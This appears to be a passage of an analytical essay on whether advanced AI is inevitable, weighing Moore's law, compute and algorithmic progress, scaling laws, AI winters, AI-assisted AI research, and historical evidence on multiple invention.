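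The shared forecast also restrained designers. A more ambitious machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few customers paid over $20 million. MacKenzie therefore compares such a trend to an institution, which continues because people have an interest in it and build it into their plans. Carver Mead, the engineer who named Moore's law, similarly said it was "really about people's belief system".

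In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, a 2009 essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly replies that belief in progress can't be enough to produce it. Investors would have liked solar panels and batteries to improve as fast as chips, but those technologies didn't. Both became roughly 90% cheaper over the following decade or so, which weakens the comparison, but chips still improved faster. Kelly also notes that some trends began before anyone had noticed them. Magnetic storage was already improving exponentially in 1956, and Ray Kurzweil's estimates of calculations per second per $1,000 rise through five kinds of machine from about 1900, when nobody was following a roadmap for computers.

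Chips also had an unusual physical advantage. In most engineering, improving one thing makes another worse, but shrinking transistors made chips faster and more reliable while reducing their power use and cost per component. No industry body could have arranged this by agreement. Kelly's early trends are weaker evidence, because people select and plot such curves after they know which technologies succeeded. But the trends still count against the idea that planning alone produced the growth.

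Kelly's essay also contains good evidence that decisions changed the pace. IBM dominated the market for hard disks and improved their storage density by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991. Faster improvement was physically possible, but IBM was content with this rate, which protected its profits. When competitors began improving faster, IBM ordered its engineers to achieve 60% a year, and by the late 1990s the industry was exceeding 100%. Over a decade, growth of 25% a year multiplies density by about 9, and growth of 60% by about 110.

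Clock speed, the number of processing cycles a chip completes each second, shows how little a roadmap can do when physical limits get in the way. The 2001 roadmap had speeds growing by 17% a year. In 2007 its working group cut this to 8% because faster chips would have used too much power. By 2013, Kahng reports, 4% looked more likely. The group could already see speeds flattening in 2007, but it chose 8% because it feared that a forecast of zero would stall other innovations the industry needed. The forecast was partly meant to influence the industry, but clock speeds stayed nearly flat.

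MacKenzie himself accepts that the material world helps determine which patterns can last, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Physics allowed an unusually long series of improvements in chips, and people decided how quickly to pursue them. If this is right, progress in computing depends on what people decide. But stopping it would require changing the decisions of many competing firms, each of which expected the others to continue.

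### Eighteen times the effort

Those firms have also had to spend more and more to keep doubling the density of chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. To estimate the number of researchers in each year, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, counting only part of the spending of companies with other businesses. They then divided the total by the average income of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have paid for, although some of it went on equipment and materials.

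This research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at a roughly constant rate. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues tried other ways of deciding which spending to count and got factors between 8 and 26. Counting only Intel gives a factor of 347, which is misleading because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

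Bloom and colleagues assume constant growth, which is generous for the last few years of the period. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* describes a "scaling gap" since 2008, in which a new generation of manufacturing technology no longer doubled chip density. Kahng found that transistor counts still matched the roadmap, but recent server chips had grown to about twice the area it assumed. Bloom and colleagues point out that a slowdown would mean research productivity had fallen even further.

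Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short blog post, objects that "harder" is an odd word for this. Today's researchers are doubling a transistor density that is already millions of times higher than in 1971, so it takes more of them. Measured by transistors added per researcher, their productivity has risen enormously. The criticism of the word is fair, but achieving the next doubling on time still means paying for more research than the last one needed.

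There were about 21.5 doublings from 1971 to 2014, at two years each. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If this continued and progress were proportional to effort, each doubling would take roughly 14% longer than the last once funding stopped growing.

| Research effort (illustration) | Next doubling | Next five doublings | Next ten doublings |
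|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising by 14% per doubling | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Stays at its present level | 2 years | 13 years | 39 years |
| Falls by half and stays there | 4 years | 27 years | 79 years |

The true effect of a cut might be smaller. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, losing half of them would slow progress by less than half. The calculation also leaves out physical limits, which could make later doublings much harder or impossible. Still, even a permanent halving of research would only delay improvements in chips, though it would move some of them from the 2040s to the next century.

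### Few suppliers and large debts

A few companies now do the hardest work. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most leading-edge chips, with Samsung and Intel as its main rivals. Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers use for AI and relies mainly on TSMC to make them. These processors also need fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

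The growth of computing therefore depends on a few companies, and a single event could interrupt it. A war over Taiwan or a fire in a critical factory could delay AI everywhere, and replacing TSMC's most advanced plants would take years. This concentration is also why export controls on chips can have any effect. On the other hand, these companies also sell to makers of phones, cars and ordinary computers, so they would still have customers if AI developers stopped buying.

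Data centers also need electricity. The largest new sites are designed to use a gigawatt or more, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company can order processors faster than a utility can build power lines and generating plants, so a local shortage of power can delay a data center even when its owner has plenty of money.

For years the largest cloud companies paid for their data centers mostly out of profits, but in 2025 they began borrowing far more by selling bonds. They must repay that debt even if AI earns less than lenders expect. Some of the financing is also circular, as when a chip maker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on its chips. The sale looks like independent demand, but the seller partly funded it, and trouble at one company quickly affects the other.

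### Would a crash or a physical limit stop progress?

Telecommunications companies went through something similar around 2000. In the late 1990s they borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber because they expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Their share prices then collapsed, and in 2002 two of the best-known builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, filed for bankruptcy. Much of their fiber had never carried traffic. But the cables stayed in the ground, new owners bought them cheaply, and internet traffic kept growing. Hilbert and López's measurements, which show rapid growth in two-way telecommunication up to 2007, cover the years of the crash.

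An AI crash could do more lasting damage than a fiber crash in one respect. Fiber is useful for decades, while AI processors become outdated within several years, so an investor who bought a failed data center in 2035 might get little from it except the building and its power connection. In the first year or two after a crash, though, cheap processors could help surviving developers, and universities and small companies might be able to afford experiments that are now beyond them. People would also still know how to build the chips and models.

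The slower harm would come from cuts to research. Kahng wrote in 2013 that resources for the chip roadmap had not recovered from the downturn of 2008 and 2009. The number of transistors per chip kept rising in those years, so weaker coordination didn't stop progress, although it may have done some harm. A crash would end progress for good only if it kept investors away permanently or destroyed the market for chips in general. Mody names a breakdown of the global economy as the kind of event that would end Moore's law. An ordinary financial crisis, even a bad one, is much more likely to delay progress than to end it.

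Physical limits are a more serious obstacle, because they do not go away when the economy recovers. Transistors are made of atoms, so they cannot shrink indefinitely. The last international roadmap, quoted in AnandTech's *Looking to the Future*, dismissed predictions that Moore's law was about to end, on the grounds that whenever one method of improving chips had run out, another had taken over. Chip makers had already replaced the basic type of transistor several times and were starting to stack components in three dimensions.

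This record is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the next replacement will succeed. The industry also didn't always recover what it had lost. When clock speeds stopped rising, it put more processors on each chip, which happened to suit neural networks but did little for programs that had to run one step at a time.

If chips stopped improving, companies could still build more of them, but each tenfold increase in compute would cost about ten times as much and need about ten times the electricity. Developers could probably afford one such increase, and perhaps two. After that, they would have to get better results from the compute they already had.

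## How much of AI's progress comes from computing power?

If developers could no longer buy much more compute, the effect on AI progress would depend on how much of that progress had come from compute. Several well-known forecasters assumed that compute would matter most. They estimated how much calculation the human brain does, worked out when computers would match it, and expected human-level AI around then or some years later.

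### Forecasts from the brain's computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, which picks out edges and movement. Computer vision programs did similar work, so he could estimate the speed needed to replace a retina and then scale it up to the size of the brain. In a 1998 paper, his estimate was about 100 trillion instructions a second, and from the trend in prices he expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s.

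Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, relied on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants accepted Moravec's earlier estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, while another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, the first gap would take about 20 years to close and the second about 66, so disagreement about the brain's computing power alone could move the date by about 46 years.

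In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020. He expected better scanners to show engineers how the brain works, so that they could copy its methods in software and reach human-level AI by the end of the 2020s.

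Moravec's hardware forecast was quite accurate. In 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do around 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Kurzweil was too optimistic, since $1,000 in 2020 bought at most a few hundredths of the computing power he expected. The period Vinge predicted has four years left. But that graphics card alone did not provide a human-level mind, and today's AI came from training neural networks on text, with little help from brain scans.

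These forecasts mostly concerned the computing needed to run a mind, but training one takes far more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A machine running at the speed Moravec estimated for the brain would have needed more than 6,000 years to perform that many operations.

Vinge expected software to lag behind hardware because writing it would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation". In 2010, Chalmers went further and called software the main bottleneck. He was right that matching the brain's speed would not be enough, but neural networks, an old idea, soon succeeded on faster machines.

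### The bitter lesson

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that compute had mattered more than clever design throughout the history of AI. Researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and those programs kept losing to general methods that could use more compute. The chess computer that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching through huge numbers of moves, which disappointed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as compute grows.

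His explanation is economic. Over the few years that a research project lasts, the available compute hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is the best way to improve results. Over a somewhat longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and the built-in knowledge often makes the additional compute harder to use. The lesson therefore depends on computing continuing to get cheaper, and human knowledge would be worth more if prices stopped falling.

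The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. For example, engineers designed image networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture, and people had to collect and label the training examples. It is also easy to remember the methods that succeeded and forget others that failed despite being able to use more compute.

Even with these qualifications, Sutton's argument supports the inevitability thesis. If advanced AI mostly requires general methods and a lot of compute, companies can get closer to it by spending money, whereas if it required a deep theory of intelligence, progress might stall indefinitely until someone thought of one. But his argument is only about which methods work better than others, and the best available method could still fall short of advanced AI.

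### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws describe the benefit of extra compute more precisely. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage known as pretraining. The model's loss measures how poor its predictions are on average. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the same quantity as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text. In 2020 he and several colleagues showed that loss falls smoothly as developers add compute. The usual formula is

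loss = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is compute and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

The exponent b is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a value of 0.093 from experiments with small models. The influential Chinchilla paper (2022) reports 0.154, using different data and a different way of dividing text into pieces. At 0.093, ten times as much compute removes 19% of the loss above E, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. At 0.154, the figures are 30% and about 90 times.

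Developers can fit a scaling law to small, cheap training runs and use it to forecast the results of a large one before paying for it. This makes a billion-dollar run less risky and therefore easier to fund. But even if a company can forecast what it would get from ten times the compute, it still has to decide whether to buy that compute.

Loss is also an indirect measure of what a model can do. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate that a model scoring 50% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a second stage in which developers train a model by rewarding good results, such as correct solutions to science problems. Kaplan explains that models learn to write code and act as useful assistants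 during this stage.

### Dividing the credit

Models have also improved because researchers found methods that achieve the same result with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If this year's methods need a third as much compute as last year's for the same result, each unit of physical compute now counts as three units of effective compute, with last year as the base.

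Researchers can roughly count physical compute. Algorithmic progress is harder to observe, so they usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists measure productivity. The method has the same weakness, because mistakes about the effect of compute end up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

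*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites an early study of several areas of computing by the researcher Katja Grace, who found that better algorithms had contributed between half as much as better hardware and about as much. In 2024 Epoch AI's Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

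Ho's estimates imply that over the whole period, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient while compute grew by a factor of about 10 million. Counted in powers of ten, algorithms account for nearly 40% of the growth in effective compute. But the newest models usually had both the newest methods and the most compute, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Gundlach and colleagues mention one critic who thinks correcting for this might reduce the estimated gain from algorithms by a factor of about ten.

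Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 they would get by multiplying the separate effects. Adding published estimates for other improvements still left the total gain under 100-fold.

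They found most of the missing gain when they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text, as the Chinchilla paper had recommended, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they measured cut it by only 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360, within a factor of seven of Ho's figure. At the scale of their small experiments, algorithms had improved only about 20-fold in a decade, more slowly than chips.

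The result depends on a long extrapolation from the experiments, whose largest models had 29 million adjustable numbers, to leading models, which in 2023 had hundreds of billions or more. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would therefore change the result a lot. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt that algorithmic progress has a single rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing Transformers with one further improvement would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs. The same series would show no growth compared with ordinary Transformers, because the improvement makes a Transformer twice as efficient whatever its size.

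Mertens and colleagues attribute much more to compute, which they estimate accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated the separate effects of compute, release date and developer. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while the compute used for the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold.

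The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates the role of compute. The top early model in the sample was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was stronger and had used far more compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The 7.5-fold gain in efficiency equals about 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, compute would account for a little over half of the growth in effective compute.

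The results for smaller models are less affected by this problem. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell by a factor of 50. Better methods thus greatly reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities, but new capabilities have usually required more compute as well as better methods.

| Estimate | Evidence | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
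| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Small experiments | about 1.3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods only | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold |

Other estimates are much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Some of this spread comes from measuring different things, such as the compute needed to match an old model or to build a better one. Threefold a year is reasonable for a rough calculation, but the true rate could easily be twice or half that.

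### What if spending stopped growing?

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. If developers froze their spending and cheaper chips alone increased their compute 1.35-fold a year, effective compute would still grow about fourfold, since 1.35 × 3 = 4.05.

| Illustration | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
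|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 2.8 years |
| Spending frozen | 1.35-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold | 4.9 years |
| Spending frozen, chips stop improving | no growth | 3-fold | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Spending frozen, algorithms slow too | 1.35-fold | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 9.8 years |

These rates are invented but close to published ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5-fold growth from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold.

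The trend in the first row cannot continue for long. If compute grows fourfold every year and chips account for only 1.35-fold, spending has to grow about threefold every year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would be followed by one costing roughly $230 billion five years later. Spending growth will therefore probably slow even if no government asks for it.

The difference between the second row and the last matters because the two factors are not independent. Brundage pointed out that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. Gundlach's results suggest another connection. If the best methods show their advantage only at large scale, a researcher with little compute may test one, see a small gain and move on. A freeze on compute would then slow algorithmic progress too.

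*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another reading of the same results. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that make better use of small ones, as university researchers already do. Both readings are plausible, and the data can't show which is right because compute grew throughout the years these studies cover. In the example, a 1,000-fold gain under a spending freeze would take about five years if algorithmic progress were unaffected and about ten if it slowed from threefold to 1.5-fold a year.

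### The AI winters

AI has sometimes progressed slowly while computing improved quickly. Historians call two of these periods AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain cut most of its support for AI research. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, also reduced its AI funding in the mid-1970s. Meanwhile, the number of transistors on Intel's processors rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 29,000 in 1978.

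In the early 1980s, funding returned for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. They worked on narrow problems, but they were expensive to maintain and failed badly outside their specialty. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, partly because cheaper, ordinary workstations had become fast enough to do the same work. DARPA made further cuts, and funding stayed low into the 1990s, even as Intel's processors went from 275,000 transistors in 1985 to 3.1 million in 1993.

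Moravec argued that from about 1960 to 1990, AI researchers used progress in computing to get cheaper machines and more of them, while the power available to a single AI program stayed at around a million instructions a second. When that power began to rise, he said, AI improved with it. If he was right, the AI winters are poor evidence against the value of compute. They are still evidence that general progress in computing doesn't automatically reach AI, because somebody has to decide to use the compute for AI.

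The winters show that a loss of money and confidence can slow AI for a decade or more, even during a boom in computing. Still, a few groups kept working on neural networks with modest funding, and cheaper hardware made it steadily easier for them to try again. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto won a large image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained in about a week on two gaming graphics cards that had sold for around $500 each. Funding returned quickly after that.

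This recovery fits Chalmers's category of disinclination. Funders had lost interest, but no law stopped researchers from continuing, and nobody monitored what they did with their computers. The recovery suggests, in line with Bostrom's reasoning about neglected technologies, that a lack of interest is unlikely to keep AI from arriving. A ban that governments enforced might still prevent such a recovery.

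### AI that does AI research

In the calculations so far, people do the research. If AI systems could do it, progress might depend much less on how many researchers a company can hire. Chalmers describes an extreme version, the "speed explosion". Suppose chip designers are programs running on the computers they improve, and they need two years to double the computers' speed. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series would take four years. Physical limits would stop it long before then, and faster design wouldn't remove the time needed to manufacture chips.

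Software research has fewer such delays, and AI now does a substantial part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its own researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success also varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of the time at inference coding, which involves writing the software that runs a finished model.

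OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. In interviews, they credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher said they had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of this judgment, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The participants described their experiments, and the same coding agent carried them all out, so programming skill did not affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia processor. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much processor time a model and the best expert on each problem needed to reach the same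 score.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Since finding better algorithms takes compute, a researcher that needs less than half as many processor hours can partly substitute for buying more processors. However, the models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Somebody else had also chosen the problems, which, unlike many research questions, gave quick feedback and had answers that were easy to check.

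METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence of the effect on real progress. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

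METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and there was no control group of researchers working without AI. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), though AI companies do give it access to their models.

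A METR note from August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimization and called this "somewhat of a puzzle". Companies may be keeping their best methods secret, or agents may be producing many small improvements that don't add up to much. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's researchers were running a record number of experiments by August, but they also had much more compute, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

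Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. A large gap is plausible because real research is messier than a benchmark. But agents much weaker than forecast could still speed up research if they are cheap and people check their work.

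In the earlier example, efficiency grew threefold a year. If AI help doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, researchers would make two years' worth of gains in one, and efficiency would grow ninefold a year. With spending frozen, effective compute would then grow 1.35 × 9, or about 12-fold, a year, as fast as before the freeze. METR's figure of 1.9 is close to a doubling, but it measures the overall improvement of one company's models while its compute was still growing. The agents also run on processors, so a developer with a frozen budget would have to take some of the compute for them from the experiments they were meant to improve.

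## If one developer holds back, will another build the same thing?

If a company decides not to build advanced AI because it worries about the technology, the effect depends largely on whether someone else would soon build much the same thing. Barnett and colleagues argue that someone would. They write that the "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones, "is discovered, not forged", and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now.

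They argue that inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could make an electric light before anyone could generate electricity. They also argue that inventions appear soon after they become possible, often in several places. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that the world now uses to smelt aluminum. Finally, they point to isolated societies that came to resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigated farming, street grids, money, tax officials and standing armies.

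Their example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train such a model first became available around 2020, only two years earlier. But this calculation assumes the use of the Transformer, which was invented in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 would have needed about 350 times as much compute with the older LSTM design, so the date depended partly on that invention.

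Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a company that sells automation, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Engineers who think automation is inevitable may be more willing to work on it. Luke Drago wrote a detailed reply in October 2025. He has an interest in the opposite conclusion because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to help individuals compete.

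In that reply, *Technocalvinism*, Drago accepts that inventions have prerequisites but denies that these fix the order. For example, he sees no reason why tools for cyberattacks must come before tools for defending against them. The structure of a tech tree supports him. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a historical tree of more than 1,550 technologies that links each one to those it descends from. If ten inventions all depend on the same earlier one but not on each other, the tree allows any of 3,628,800 orders.

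### How common is multiple discovery?

Multiple discovery occurs when different people independently make the same invention at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled the classic list of 148 cases and concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place.

They looked for inventions with more than one inventor, so their list can't show how common such inventions are. They were also generous about timing, and one entry groups Gregor Mendel's 1865 results on heredity with the work of three scientists who reached the same results in 1900. This case could support either side, since the world ignored an important discovery for 35 years and then three people made it again at almost the same time.

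The sociologist Robert Merton collected more than 260 examples of multiple discovery and argued that it is the normal pattern, so discoveries made only once need a special explanation. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) suggests that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The attention condition matters because knowledge and tools may be available for decades while hardly anyone works on the problem.

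Measuring how common multiple invention is requires a list of inventions chosen without regard to whether they were duplicated. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He counted three kinds of duplication: a description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, a serious attempt to build one, and a success or near-success. He found at least one kind for 105 inventions (55%). For 72 inventions (38%), more than one effort succeeded or came close.

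Potter tried to exclude copied inventions. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a process for vulcanizing rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber, so Hancock's work does not show that someone would have invented vulcanization without Goodyear. But historical records often don't show who knew about whose work, and Potter generally accepted historians' judgments that two efforts were independent.

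Surveys of ordinary research give much lower rates. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several of them.

| Evidence | What counts as a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historic inventions, 1800–1970 | A workable description, serious attempt or success | 55% |
| The same inventions | A success or near-success | 38% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams working on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
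| Survey of academic scientists, 1966 | Another scientist publishes first | about 2.5% per project |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | A formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |

The definitions explain some of the difference, but the importance of the idea probably explains more. In the protein data, more teams worked on the structures that looked likely to be highly cited. Matt Clancy, an economist, calculates how likely an idea is to remain unpublished if its discoverer abandons it. If others have a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10%, as it might be for an idea that people already consider important, this falls to 12%. Ideas are most likely to be missed when their importance becomes clear only afterward.

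The psychologist Dean Simonton studied multiple discovery statistically. Kelly (2010) explains that Simonton started from Ogburn and Thomas's catalog, and takes the results as evidence that inventors are close to interchangeable. Simonton's models treat the number of people who make a discovery as a matter of chance. In the simplest version, if possible inventions have an average of m independent inventors each, the share with exactly k inventors is

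e^(−m) × m^k / k!

which statisticians call a Poisson distribution. When m is 1, 37% of possible inventions have no inventor, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. Among the inventions that somebody makes, 42% then have more than one inventor. This is close to Potter's 38%, yet in the same model more than a third of possible inventions go unmade. Multiple discovery can therefore be common even when people miss a lot. More attention changes the result, however. If m rises to 3, only 5% go unmade.

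*Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on Kevin Kelly's website, notes that proving inevitability would require running history more than once. The Cold War came fairly close to doing this for mathematics, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and could find no one in America to help. Soviet scientists turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy notes that it is unclear how many of the most important results only one side had.

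For his 2026 study *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, excerpted at length on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became plausible. By these estimates, 64% appeared within 50 years of becoming plausible, but 30 took more than a century. Waits have become shorter over time, and electronic inventions had the shortest. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the airplane as a typical case. Engines were light and powerful enough by about 1880, so powered flight was feasible by the late 1880s, but the Wright brothers didn't fly until 1903.

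An AI model estimated these dates, and Potter himself isn't certain they are accurate. The sample also includes only inventions that somebody eventually made. It can't include a useful device that has been possible since 1850 but that nobody has thought of, so the true waits are probably longer than the study suggests.

### Wheels without carts

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the technologies developed by separate civilizations. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one over sixty miles long, but had no carts to use on them. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago doubts it, because people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry goods on their backs.

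Crawford (2022), in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, argues that an invention needs a market as well as technical feasibility. Where porters were cheap and the ground was rough, carts might not have been worth the trouble. If so, the case fits the theory that incentives determine what people build. But it is still evidence against the idea that people use a technology simply because they know how to make it.

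Drago also describes techniques that people lost. In the second century BC, the Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

Drago also objects, more generally, that nobody could show the thesis to be false. Barnett and colleagues allow that societies can restrain some technologies, such as those with good substitutes, but not those that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. Drago argues that this lets them explain any outcome. If people don't develop a technology, they can say that its advantage wasn't decisive or that not enough time has passed. He is right about the thesis in this loose form. To test it, supporters would have to name a technology, explain why its advantage is decisive and give a date, all before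 they know what happens, and even then a missed date would refute only that forecast, not the general thesis.

Most of Drago's examples are about when technologies appear and in what order. People did eventually build complex calculating machines and better concrete, although the delay of more than a thousand years was significant. The unused wheel is a stronger example because Mesoamerica went without carts until the Spanish arrived, which shows that a society can do without a useful technology for a very long time. But other societies had carts, and the Spanish brought them to the Americas. If anyone builds advanced AI, the rest of the world will probably hear about it and try to copy it, so a few countries abstaining would not stop it from existing.

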